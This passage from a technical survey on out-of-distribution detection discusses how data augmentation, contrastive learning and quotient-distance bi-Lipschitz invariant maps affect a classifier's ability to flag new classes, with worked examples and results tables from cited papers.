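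Newer detectors for ordinary networks still have difficulty with surface change. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used surface-changed images as the familiar set and ordinary photographs of other classes as the unfamiliar one. Fourteen existing detectors had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.690. The paper's own method, which checks whether an object's parts fit together as expected, reached 0.796. This suggests that comparing parts and their arrangement is less sensitive to style than comparing whole images.

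A surface change that affects familiar and unfamiliar images alike, such as fog over a road, makes both look unusual. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that the AUROC of detectors relying on the training distribution can fall to around 0.5 in such conditions. Its method keeps updating the direction that best separates familiar from unfamiliar images as new ones arrive. This raised AUROC on ImageNet by at least 0.09 over earlier methods, but it requires a stream of images taken in similar conditions, including some unfamiliar ones.

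A surface change can make new content harder to detect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded images of new classes by how much their content and appearance differed from the training data. Detectors did best when the content was very different but the appearance was similar. In ImageNet-OOD's tests, by contrast, a change of style made familiar objects look new. A single correction, such as subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every sketch, would therefore not work in general.

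### Whether a cat is new to a dog-and-vehicle classifier

Training data may not determine whether an input is new content or a surface change. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. If it has learned to recognise dogs, a cat is a new class. If it has instead learned to separate animals from vehicles, which also fits the training data, a cat is a surface change because it is an animal that looks different from those in the training set.

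Whether a cat should count as new depends on what the classifier is for. If it controls a door that should open for the family dog, the system should treat a cat as new, not as a dog. If it counts animals and vehicles on a road, labelling a cat "dog" does no harm, and flagging every cat would waste someone's time. The training data could be identical in both cases, as with the extreme value of x2.

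In ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the ambiguous cases. They use WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, to find the broadest categories that would still keep the familiar classes apart, and then exclude any new class that belongs to one of them. For a classifier that separates dogs from vehicles, this would exclude cats. The remaining images are new under either interpretation, which makes the test cleaner, but a classifier in use will still be given ambiguous images such as those of cats.

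Li and colleagues likewise argue that the user has to define what counts as unfamiliar. They imagine a training set with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat, so each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learns how common every breed is will treat a typical dog as much more unusual than a typical cat. This would be useful for finding rare breeds, but not for finding other species. To find other species, the model should ignore breed and record only whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

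Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag familiar classes whose appearance has changed. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes a test that counts them as familiar, on the grounds that a blurry dog is still a dog. *ClusterMine* (2025) describes an ideal detector as sensitive to new content and robust to surface change. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats both new content and surface change as shifts to detect. If a detector rated every sketch of a familiar object as more unfamiliar than every photograph, its AUROC would be 1 on the task of detecting sketches. It would be 0 if the task were to detect photographs of new objects and the sketches counted as familiar.

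### Detecting new classes and detecting mistakes

Another approach, called failure detection, is to flag inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whatever the reason. A sketch of a dog should pass if the classifier labels it correctly and be flagged if the classifier labels it "teapot". Images of new classes always count as mistakes, because the classifier has no correct label to give them.

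Yang and colleagues scored the same detectors on this task. With ordinary photographs as the familiar set, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.869 and nearest-neighbour distance had 0.550. With sketches, the figures were 0.768 and 0.472. Softmax confidence did best of the nine detectors in every comparison. It is less affected by style because it stays high as long as the classifier still gives one class most of the probability, as with the zoomed ostrich.

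The difference matters when someone has to check every flagged image. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to catch 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images that detector also flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Largest class score | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
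| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

At this threshold, a system using nearest-neighbour distance would send more than nine in ten correctly classified corrupted photographs to a person. Softmax confidence would work better, but the system would still send more than half, which would limit its use in fog or poor light.

A detector can get better at detecting new classes but worse at catching the classifier's mistakes. On ordinary photographs, using the largest class score instead of softmax confidence raised the AUROC for new classes from 0.798 to 0.805. But the largest class score was slightly worse at separating new classes from photographs the classifier had labelled correctly (0.863 compared with 0.869). The gain came from photographs of familiar classes that the classifier had labelled wrongly. The largest class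 score more often ranked these as familiar, which is correct if the aim is to find new classes but makes it worse at catching the classifier's mistakes.

Likely mistakes can remain detectable even when images are heavily corrupted. Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs until the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%. For every method except Mahalanobis distance, the uncertainty estimates separated correct from incorrect predictions almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, this separation got worse as accuracy fell. They suggest that ImageNet's greater variety may explain the difference.

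But failure detection cannot replace the detection of new classes in every application. A biologist looking for unknown species needs a system that flags them without also flagging every blurred photograph of a common one. A classifier can also be confident when it mislabels a new class, as the network trained on cars and trucks was with dogs, and failure detection based on confidence then misses the error.

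## Data augmentation as a choice of what to ignore

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples, each with the original's label. A designer who adds mirrored photographs of cats, still labelled "cat", is choosing to treat mirroring as nuisance variation, even if the original photographs contain no evidence that it is.

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) points out that augmentation changes the data distribution, not the model. If the original images show only upright rectangles, adding rotated copies gives a training set with rectangles at every angle. A tilted rectangle then counts as familiar because it lies close to a training example.

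### Altered copies and the sensitivity constraint

Augmentation works against the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition. The training loss falls when an image and its altered copy get the same prediction, and the network can easily achieve this by giving them the same features. A sensitivity constraint rules this out, as the earlier calculation of L1 showed.

The image of a vertical line from earlier is 6.3 away from its copy shifted by one pixel. If L1 is 0.5, their features must be at least 3.2 apart, so SNGP's kernel between them is at most exp(−5), or 0.007. A model trained only on the original therefore treats the shifted line as almost unrelated to it. Adding the shifted line to the training set fixes this without bringing the features closer together, because the Gaussian process then has training examples at both points in feature space.

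As with the invertible networks, the predictions can therefore be invariant even though the features are not. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a construction that works for any network. It appends extra information to the features, such as whether the image is mirrored, and uses an output layer that ignores this information. Every prediction stays the same, but the features now encode the mirroring.

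*SEIS* (2026) compares 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100 with and without affine augmentation, which combines rotation, scaling, shear and shifts. Augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from 0.28 to 0.41. It also raised a score for how well deeper layers preserve geometric information, from 0.45 to 0.62.

Flips and mild crops are also fairly safe because they rarely turn a familiar object into an unfamiliar one. Mirroring a cat never produces a fox, so even perfectly mirror-invariant features can distinguish the two. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that their SNGP networks detected unfamiliar images better after training on altered copies. Alterations are dangerous when they produce inputs that the detector should flag.

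### Copies, architecture and kernels

Training on altered copies usually makes a network only approximately invariant. For example, a network trained on ten rotations of each digit may still respond differently to an eleventh. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for regression and density estimation with known symmetries, a small random set of alterations gives the full statistical benefit on average. Exact invariance, however, requires averaging over every alteration if the model is flexible enough.

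Architecture can make the invariance exact. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the filter's responses. Pooling then combines the responses across positions, for example by taking their maximum. If a filter responds 0, 3, 0, 0 along a row and 0, 0, 3, 0 after a shift, the maximum is 3 both times. Apart from effects at the edges, this holds for every image, including those unlike anything in training. But pooling over the whole image discards where the filter responded, and no later layer can recover it.

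A third method builds the invariance into a Gaussian process's kernel. Van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, start from an ordinary kernel k and combine its values over all altered versions of both inputs. If A(x) contains the n versions of x, including x itself, the averaged kernel is

k_inv(x, x′) = (1/n²) Σ k(a, b), summed over all a in A(x) and b in A(x′).

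They write it as a sum or an integral, and dividing by n² only changes the scale.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers whose order doesn't matter, such as the weights of two parcels in a lift. The model is trained on one noise-free label, at (0, 3). The swapped input (3, 0) is √18 away, so the ordinary kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) between them is about 0.0001. Both inputs have the same two versions, so the averaged kernel between them equals the averaged kernel of either with itself, about 0.50. The remaining variance at (3, 0) is 0.50 − 0.50²/0.50 = 0.

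| Input | Share of variance left, ordinary kernel | Share of variance left, averaged kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 3), the training example | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0), its swapped copy | 1.00 | 0 |
| (3, 3), a new input | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's predictions become certain for an unseen copy but stay uncertain for a new input. That certainty is justified only to the extent that the copy can be treated as equivalent to the original. If the two numbers were doses of different drugs, the predictions would be just as certain for an untried treatment.

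Van der Wilk and colleagues prefer this method partly because adding altered copies, which are not real observations, can make a model overconfident. Suppose a function value has prior variance 1 and each label has independent noise with variance 1. One label reduces the variance to 1/2. Adding nine almost identical copies with the same label reduces it to 1/11, although there was only one measurement. The averaged kernel avoids this because the label is included only once.

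### Pulling two views together

Contrastive learning uses alterations without any labels. The training procedure makes two altered views of each image, such as two crops with different colours. It pulls their features together and pushes them away from those of other images. Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, give the usual loss, called InfoNCE. For an image x, another view x⁺ and other images x_1 to x_K, it averages

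−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ_k exp(s(x, x_k)/τ)) ],

where s is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors and τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With τ at 0.5 and one other image, a similarity of 0.9 between the views and 0.1 to the other image gives a loss of 0.18. If the views were no more similar than that, the loss would be 0.69.

Mashiah and colleagues describe the alterations as filtering out information specific to one view. The loss applies directly to the features, or to a small extra layer on top of them, so the choice of alterations matters more than it does in training with labels. Features that record an image's tint, for example, make two views with different tints harder to match.

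### Pushing some alterations apart

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that some alterations help detection when the network learns to treat them as different inputs. They still trained the network to pull together views of an image made by the usual crops, flips and colour changes. But they also rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and trained the network to push the three rotated versions away from the original and from each other. A second loss trained the network to tell which rotation had been applied.

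The basic detector scores a new image by finding the most similar training image and multiplying their cosine similarity by the length of the new image's feature vector. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors because training can easily reduce the loss by lengthening them. The full method repeats the calculation for all four rotations and adds the rotation classifier's scores.

In the main test, the network trains on one class and must detect all the others. CSI's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.943, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broad classes, it was 0.896, compared with 0.798. Tack and colleagues then tried other alterations on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning without any of them scored 0.879.

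| Added alteration | AUROC if pulled together | AUROC if pushed apart | How well the basic network detects altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 | 0.852 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 0.731 | 0.907 | 0.838 |
| Blanking out a patch | 0.843 | 0.885 | 0.795 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.760 |
| Noise | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.744 |
| Edge filter | 0.850 | 0.883 | 0.692 |

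They use the last column to choose which alteration to push apart, picking the one that already looks most unfamiliar to the basic network. This rule identifies the two most useful alterations but ranks the rest poorly, since blanking out a patch comes third in that column but fifth in usefulness. Its advantage is that it needs no examples of truly unfamiliar images.

The ordinary alterations also improved detection. Removing crops from the basic method lowered AUROC from 0.879 to 0.557, and removing colour changes lowered it to 0.788. Presumably, without crops the network can match two views by comparing pixels, so it learns little about the object. Discarding some variation can therefore improve detection because the network has to learn other features.

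CSI's gain came partly from better features, which reached 0.913 with the basic score. The rest came from scoring all the rotations and using the classifier. The features did not improve recognition of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where a simple classifier trained on them was 90.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the basic method.

### Why the same alteration can help or hurt

Tack and colleagues suggest that rotated images act as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. A network that has to separate upright horses from rotated horses must learn where the legs and head belong. A ship or a frog is unlikely to match those features. Training the network to represent the rotations similarly has the opposite effect, because it penalises any feature that depends on which way up the horse is.

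Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, offer a geometric explanation. The contrastive loss pushes different images apart even when they all belong to one class. With enough images, it spreads their features evenly over a sphere, so an unfamiliar image always lands near a familiar one. For example, ten images spaced evenly around a circle leave no point more than 18 degrees from the nearest image. If rotated copies occupy three quarters of the circle, the originals must fit into the remaining quarter, and an unfamiliar image can be as much as 135 degrees from the nearest original.

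Their own version of the method raised average AUROC over five datasets from 0.868 to 0.898. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. Another of their results supports the idea that the alteration has to match the novelty. On photographs of faces, where the unfamiliar images showed people with glasses, features learned by predicting rotation had an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.846 for ordinary contrastive features. Glasses make it no harder to tell which way up a face is, so training a network to predict rotation does little to make it represent them.

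Rotation also fails when familiar images have no natural orientation, since a rotated patch of gravel is still an ordinary patch of gravel. On photographs of textures, Tack and colleagues found that pushing rotated copies apart made detection worse than the basic method, while pushing noisy copies apart made it better. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) tries to choose changes more carefully by locating the core of each image. It treats copies with a damaged core as unfamiliar, while mild changes that imitate a new environment leave an image's status unchanged.

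### When the ignored change matters

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9. If the designer keeps the label "6", the training set contains nearly identical images with different labels, and no classifier can get both right. Van der Wilk and colleagues therefore distinguish strict invariance, where no rotation may change the function's output, from insensitivity, where typical small rotations change it only slightly. Rotations of up to 30 degrees either way cover sloppy handwriting without turning a 6 into a 9.

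Colour augmentation can fail in a less visible way. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to lift drums by training on photographs of blue ones, and that red drums, which never appear in training, contain acid. If a drum covers 400 pixels, changing them all from pure blue to pure red shifts the image by a Euclidean distance of √(400 × 2) ≈ 28. A detector that measured pixel distance would probably flag the change. But a designer worried about warehouse lighting adds copies in every colour, all labelled "safe to lift". The nearest training example to a red drum is now a recoloured blue one at distance zero.

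The first mistake causes errors on ordinary 6s and 9s, but the second does not change accuracy on blue drums, so ordinary testing would not reveal it.

Strong colour changes during training reduce accuracy when colour carries information. In *Planckian Jitter* (2022), removing the standard colour alteration from contrastive training raised accuracy on a flower-recognition task by 12.75 percentage points. Using more realistic colour changes instead raised it further, so the problem was the kind of change rather than colour alteration itself.

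The effect on detection is less predictable. In their study of ink on photographs of skin lesions, Anthony and colleagues also trained classifiers with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation. Light changes raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance by 0.045 for ink coloured like the lesions and 0.072 for other ink, and hardly affected accuracy. The same training lowered the AUROC of another detector, GradNorm, by 0.13 for lesion-coloured ink. Heavy changes lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Ink differs from skin in shape as well as colour, which may be why making the classifiers less sensitive to colour did not always hurt detection.

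### Recent evidence on training recipes

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the largest recent comparison, tests 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on each of 56 networks. The networks share the same 50-layer architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but with different augmentations and other training methods. Up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.2%, more accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar images better (rank correlation 0.38). Above that accuracy, the relationship was slightly negative (−0.08).

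That second correlation is tiny, and it is an average over detectors that differ widely. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Detectors that depend on unusually large feature values or class scores got worse the most with newer training recipes, while detectors based on distances or feature statistics were steadier.

Krumpl and colleagues single out MixUp and CutMix among the causes. MixUp blends two images and their labels, so a mix of 70% dog photograph and 30% truck photograph is labelled "70% dog, 30% truck". CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Both methods train a network to ignore a change, but they also train it how to behave between classes. Networks trained with them had more compressed features and a narrower range of top class scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

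*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports a similar split between detectors. Training with MixUp lowered AUROC by 0.153 for Energy, which uses the class scores, and by 0.036 for softmax confidence, but raised it by 0.025 for nearest-neighbour distance. Changing the augmentation may therefore require changing the detector too.

The best alteration also varies with the data. *TS-OOD* (2025) tests contrastive learning on time series, such as sensor recordings. The ranking of alterations differed widely between datasets. On one dataset, average AUROC was 0.76 with changes to the signal's magnitude and 0.61 with added jitter.

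### Learning what to ignore from the data

One can also use the training data to choose the alterations, rather than fixing them in advance. Van der Wilk and colleagues do this with the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the training labels when averaged over all the functions it allows. One can compute it by predicting each label in turn from those before it, so an invariance raises the marginal likelihood if it helps the model predict later labels from earlier ones.

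In the earlier example with pairs of numbers, suppose both kernels are scaled to a prior variance of 1, the label noise has variance 0.1, and the label at (0, 3) is 1. If the label at (3, 0) is also 1, the ordinary kernel gives that label a probability density of 0.24 and the averaged kernel gives it 0.89, which supports the invariance by a factor of almost four. If the label at (3, 0) is −1, the ordinary kernel still gives 0.24 but the averaged kernel gives 0.00007, so a single clear counterexample is evidence against the invariance by a factor of about 3,700.

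On MNIST, learning a range of affine transformations this way reduced a Gaussian process's error from 2.15% to 1.35%. Learning rotations alone reduced it only to 2.08%, so stretching and shearing evidently mattered more. The optimisation was not fully reliable. On digits rotated to every angle, a model with built-in rotation did better than one that learned it, even though the marginal likelihood was correctly higher for the model with built-in rotation.

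*Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) extends the approach to deep networks by approximating the marginal likelihood. *LieAugmenter* (2025) trains the alterations together with the predictor and is meant to find symmetries that nobody listed beforehand. Earlier methods such as InstaAug only adjusted how strongly to apply alterations from a given list.

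### What training data cannot reveal

All these methods can reject an invariance only if the training data contain evidence against it. Handwriting data do, because they include both 6s and 9s. But suppose the warehouse training set had only blue, green and grey drums, all safe to lift. Colour would then be irrelevant to every label, and the marginal likelihood would favour ignoring it. That inference is reasonable given the data, but it would leave the model unable to distinguish the first red drum from the others by its colour.

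Better training methods cannot entirely remove this problem. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that no finite training procedure can guarantee detecting all unfamiliar data without some restriction on what that data can be.

One response is to choose the alterations using data from the place where the system will work. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) creates artificial anomalies by altering normal images, and adjusts the alterations until the results resemble unlabelled images that include some real anomalies. Across 41 tasks, this method did significantly better than methods with hand-chosen settings. It also partly answers the complaint in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) that cherry-picked alterations have created an "illusion of success" in anomaly detection. But the unlabelled images help only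 with the kinds of anomaly they contain, so images from a warehouse that has not yet had any red drums would not help the system detect them.

Another reply uses what the designer knows about the nuisance, which is often more than they know about future hazards. In *NFAD* (2026), the designer changes conditions such as lighting in images of normal products. The method records which directions the features move in and removes those directions before looking for defects. This raised average AUROC by 0.10 across eight pretrained networks, though the gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.20. It suits a factory, where engineers know how the lamps vary but not how the next part will break. It is less safe in the warehouse if red light and red paint move the features in the same direction.

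A designer can also keep the information and learn to predict how it changes. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) trains invariant features alongside a second set that shifts by a predictable amount under each alteration. The invariant set can recognise a drum in any light, while the second still records its colour. To detect the red drum, the detector has to compare the second set's features with those of the original photographs, not the recoloured copies, but it will then also raise an alarm when someone installs a red lamp.

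## Distances that count equivalent inputs as the same

A designer who knows which changes to ignore can build them into the distance instead of the training data. Two inputs then count as close if these changes can turn them into versions that are close to each other. Under such a distance, features can be exactly invariant to these changes and still satisfy the bi-Lipschitz condition with L1 above zero.

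### The quotient distance

The construction starts from a group of changes to the input. This is a set that includes leaving the input alone, where every change can be undone by a change in the set and any two changes made in succession equal a single change in the set. Shifts of an image form a group if pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. A shift g moves the pixel values of any two images x and y in the same way, so it also preserves the distance between them: ‖gx − gy‖ = ‖x − y‖.

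The orbit of an input x, written [x], is the set of all its versions gx. The quotient distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between their members:

d([x],[y]) = min over g of ‖x − gy‖.

Changing one of the two inputs is enough, because making the same change to both does not affect the distance between them. The table applies this to the earlier image of a vertical line, treating shifted images as equivalent.

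| Change to the line | Pixel distance | Quotient distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move it ten pixels to the right | 6.3 | 0 |
| Add a bar, making a 7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Erase it | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Reduce the contrast | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The shifted line is now closer to the original than the 7 is, as it should be. But the 7 is still no further away than the low-contrast copy, because the quotient distance removes only differences due to transformations in the chosen group, which doesn't include changes in contrast.

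In *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023) list other data with natural groups. One can number the atoms of a molecule in any order, turn a biological specimen before measuring it, or start an audio recording a second later.

### Only the lower bound conflicts with invariance

An exactly invariant map cannot be bi-Lipschitz in the input distance. In the quotient distance the condition is

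L1 d([x],[y]) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L2 d([x],[y]).

For an image and its shifted copy, all three terms are zero, so the condition holds whatever L1 is.

The upper bound carries over from the input distance unchanged. Suppose f is invariant and ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L2‖x − y‖ for all inputs. Since f(gy) = f(y), the bound also gives

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ = ‖f(x) − f(gy)‖ ≤ L2‖x − gy‖

for every change g. Choosing the g that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into L2 d([x],[y]). Conversely, a map that is smooth in the quotient distance is equally smooth in the input distance, because the quotient distance is never the larger of the two. Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, prove a slightly more general version of this.

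Invariance therefore conflicts only with the lower bound of the bi-Lipschitz condition. An invariant network can use spectral normalisation as well as any other network can, but it cannot use residual blocks with a limit below 1, because these keep every pair of distinct inputs apart, including an image and its shifted copy.

### A worked example with two equivalent versions

The simplest group has two transformations, one that leaves the input unchanged and one that reverses the sign of every number in it. Swapping a loudspeaker's two wires reverses the sign of the audio signal, with hardly any audible effect. The quotient distance between x and y is the smaller of ‖x − y‖ and ‖x + y‖.

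The matrix xxᵀ is an obvious invariant. Its entries are the products of pairs of numbers in x, so x and −x give the same matrix. But the map from x to xxᵀ is not bi-Lipschitz. An input of length c is at distance c from zero, while its features are at distance c². The features are therefore 100 times closer to zero than the input when c = 0.01, and 100 times farther from zero when c = 100.

Dividing by the length of x fixes both problems. Let f(x) = xxᵀ/‖x‖, with f(0) = 0, and let the distance between two matrices be the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries. This map has lower constant 1 and upper constant √2.

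To prove it, let a and b be the lengths of x and y, and let t be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between 0 and 1. (If either input is zero, the two distances are equal.) Multiplying out the squares gives

d([x],[y])² = a² + b² − 2abt,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = a² + b² − 2abt².

Since t² is at most t, the feature distance is at least the quotient distance. For the upper bound, subtracting the second line from twice the first gives (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − t)². This is never negative, so the squared feature distance is at most twice the squared quotient distance.

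For x = (3, 0) and y = (−3, 0.1), the input distance is about 6, but the quotient distance is 0.1 and the feature distance is about 0.141. The input (0, 3) is not close to x or its equivalent (−3, 0), and both its quotient distance and its feature distance from x are about 4.2.

In a Gaussian process with SNGP's kernel, using the features f instead of the raw inputs reduces uncertainty at y, the slightly disturbed reversed copy of x, but leaves it high at the new input (0, 3). Suppose the only training example is x, without noise. On the raw inputs, practically all the prior variance remains at both y and (0, 3). On the features, about 2% remains at y and practically all of it at (0, 3).

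### How much distortion is unavoidable

The distortion is the ratio L2/L1. At a distortion of 1, features reproduce the quotient distance exactly, apart from scale. Cahill and colleagues prove that when an input and its negative count as the same, and inputs have at least two numbers, every map into Euclidean features has a distortion of at least √2.

A loop of inputs shows why. Rotating a vector of length 1 through half a circle takes it to its negative, which counts as the same input. The orbits along the way form a closed loop of length π, and opposite points on this loop are √2 apart. In Euclidean space, a closed loop whose opposite points are at least √2 apart must be at least π√2 long. If L1 is 1, the features must therefore stretch the loop by a factor of at least √2.

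This error is small for a detector. The training example with the nearest features is at most 1.41 times as far away, in quotient distance, as the truly nearest example. A single residual block with a limit of 0.9 guarantees only a factor of 19.

Other groups are easier or harder. The table gives the smallest possible distortion where Cahill and colleagues report it.

| Inputs that count as equivalent | Smallest distortion |
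| --- | --- |
| A list of numbers in any order | 1 |
| x and −x | 1.41 |
| A point in the plane after any number of quarter turns | 1.53 |
| An infinite sequence of numbers, shifted by any whole number of places | Unknown, at least 1.3 |
| An infinite list of points in space, in any order | No bi-Lipschitz map exists |

Real data are finite, and a suitable map does exist for a finite list of points. But the impossibility result implies that the map's distortion must grow without limit as the list gets longer. This could matter for laser scans, which consist of thousands of unordered points.

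### Max filters

A more general method compares the input x with templates. For a template z, the max filter is the largest value of ⟨x, gz⟩ over all changes g, where ⟨x, gz⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in x and gz. It measures how well x matches the best-fitting version of z. When the changes are shifts of an image, a convolutional layer with an image-sized filter, followed by max pooling over the whole image, computes the max filter.

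One template is rarely enough to distinguish every pair of orbits. For sign reversal in the plane, the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1) give |x1| and |x2|. These values are the same for (1, 1) and (1, −1), although the two points are not equivalent. Adding the template (1, 1) gives |x1 + x2|, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 0 for (1, −1). The three values together distinguish every pair of orbits, and the map has a lower constant of 0.62 and an upper constant of 1.73.

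Balan and Tsoukanis (2024) prove in *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* that, for finite groups, a set of max filters is bi-Lipschitz in the quotient distance if it gives different features to any two inputs that are not equivalent. The same holds for a wider family of maps, which sort a template's match scores and keep chosen positions in the sorted list. It does not hold for all invariant maps. For example, xxᵀ separates all non-equivalent inputs but fails both Lipschitz bounds.

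For an input of N numbers, 2N templates chosen at random are almost certain to suffice, which is 6,144 for a small colour photograph of 3,072 values. A finite group doesn't reduce the number of independent directions in which a typical input can change, so the theorem of Smith and colleagues against bi-Lipschitz maps into fewer dimensions still applies, and using far fewer features than input values is impossible. A quotient distance therefore makes sensitivity compatible with invariance, but it doesn't allow the usual practice of compressing an image into a few hundred features.

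The theorem on max filters also doesn't establish how large L1 is. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) compares max filters with the best possible maps. For sign reversal, max filters alone have a distortion of at least 1.66. For some groups generated by reflections, the distortion of the best max filters grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, although a distortion of 1 is possible.

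Adding a suitable linear map after the filters removes the gap. For example, for a list of three numbers whose order doesn't matter, the templates (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) give the largest number, the sum of the two largest and the sum of all three. For the list (5, 1, 2), these are 5, 7 and 8. A linear map that keeps the first output and subtracts each output from the next gives (5, 2, 1), the sorted list, and sorting preserves the quotient distance exactly. The paper proves that filters followed by a linear map come as close as desired to the smallest distortion for sign reversal, rotations of the plane and all finite reflection groups. Numerical results suggest that this may hold for other groups, but there is no general proof.

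### Why side lengths are a poor description of a triangle

Features can distinguish all inputs that are not equivalent and still nearly collapse some of them. *Bi-Lipschitz Quotient Embedding for Euclidean Group Actions on Data* (Derksen, 2024) shows this for the side lengths of triangles. Two triangles count as equivalent if one can be moved, turned or reflected to match the other, and the three side lengths determine a triangle up to these changes.

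The lower bound fails for nearly flat triangles. Suppose three rivets lie in a straight line on a steel beam, one metre apart, and the beam bends until the middle rivet is 30 mm off the line between the others. The distance from the middle rivet to each of its neighbours grows by only 0.45 mm. The quotient distance between the bent and straight beams is 24 mm, but the Euclidean distance between their lists of side lengths is only 0.6 mm. With a tenth of the bend, the quotient distance falls to a tenth and the change in side lengths to a hundredth. The ratio of the change in side lengths to the quotient distance therefore tends to zero as the bend shrinks, so no L1 above zero works.

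Derksen's alternative subtracts the average position from the points, puts the resulting coordinates into the columns of a matrix A, and uses the matrix square root of AᵀA. This square root is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is AᵀA. The map has lower constant 1 and upper constant √2 for any number of points in any number of dimensions. For one-dimensional points, without subtracting the average, it reduces to xxᵀ/‖x‖. For the beam, it gives a feature distance of 2.4 cm, exactly the quotient distance.

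In a test with a million random pairs of triangles, the side lengths differed by at least 0.23 times the quotient distance, so nearly flat triangles caused no extreme failures in this test. But the side lengths still did notably worse than the square-root features when Derksen added noise to each of 5,000 stored triangles and looked for the nearest match. The square-root features identified the right triangle about as often as the exact quotient distance did.

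### Smooth functions lose some differences

A smooth function that gives x and −x the same value must have zero slope at zero, and |x| avoids this only by having a corner there. The same constraint applies to a network that gives mirrored images the same features. If an image is its own mirror image, adding a faint pattern that is positive on the left and equally negative on the right produces one image, and subtracting the pattern produces its mirror image. The features must be the same for both, so if they vary smoothly, their rate of change in the direction of the pattern must be zero at the original image.

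Cahill and colleagues prove this in general. If some change in a finite group, other than the one that does nothing, leaves an input the same, then an invariant map that is differentiable at that input cannot have a positive lower constant. For an input of all zeros, this also holds for infinite groups of rotations and reflections. The result rules out every polynomial invariant, the traditional tool of the field.

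A smooth mirror-invariant network would barely distinguish a faint scratch on the left of a symmetrical bottle from two scratches, one on each side, that are each half as strong. ReLU units and max pooling are not smooth everywhere, so networks that use them can avoid this problem, but they don't necessarily do so.

### What sensitivity does for prediction

Keeping different orbits apart can also help a network predict. Balan and Tsoukanis show that an output layer can reproduce any smooth invariant function from bi-Lipschitz features, but that this layer may have to be up to 1/L1 times as steep as the function. If L1 is 0.01, the layer may need to turn a feature difference of 0.01 into a prediction difference of 1, so small errors in the features can cause large errors in the prediction.

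Building in invariance also doesn't limit what a network can learn, provided that the right answer is invariant. Siegel and colleagues calculated how many parameters a ReLU network applied to bi-Lipschitz invariant features needs to approximate a smooth invariant function to within ε. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows as (1/ε)^(D/2), where D is the number of dimensions left once equivalent inputs count as one. Four labelled points in space have 12 coordinates, but moving and turning them accounts for six, so D is 6. Halving the error then requires about eight times as many parameters, compared with 64 times if D were 12.

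Ordinary ReLU networks achieve the same rate without built-in invariance. The paper suggests that the advantages of building it in are that the network needs less data and is easier to train.

### Using the maps to estimate uncertainty

It is unclear whether anyone has used bi-Lipschitz invariants in this way. These papers discuss applications including nearest-neighbour search, clustering, shape analysis and navigation by the stars. Van der Wilk and colleagues use Gaussian processes with invariant kernels, which carry invariance into the uncertainty but do not bound how close two different orbits may get.

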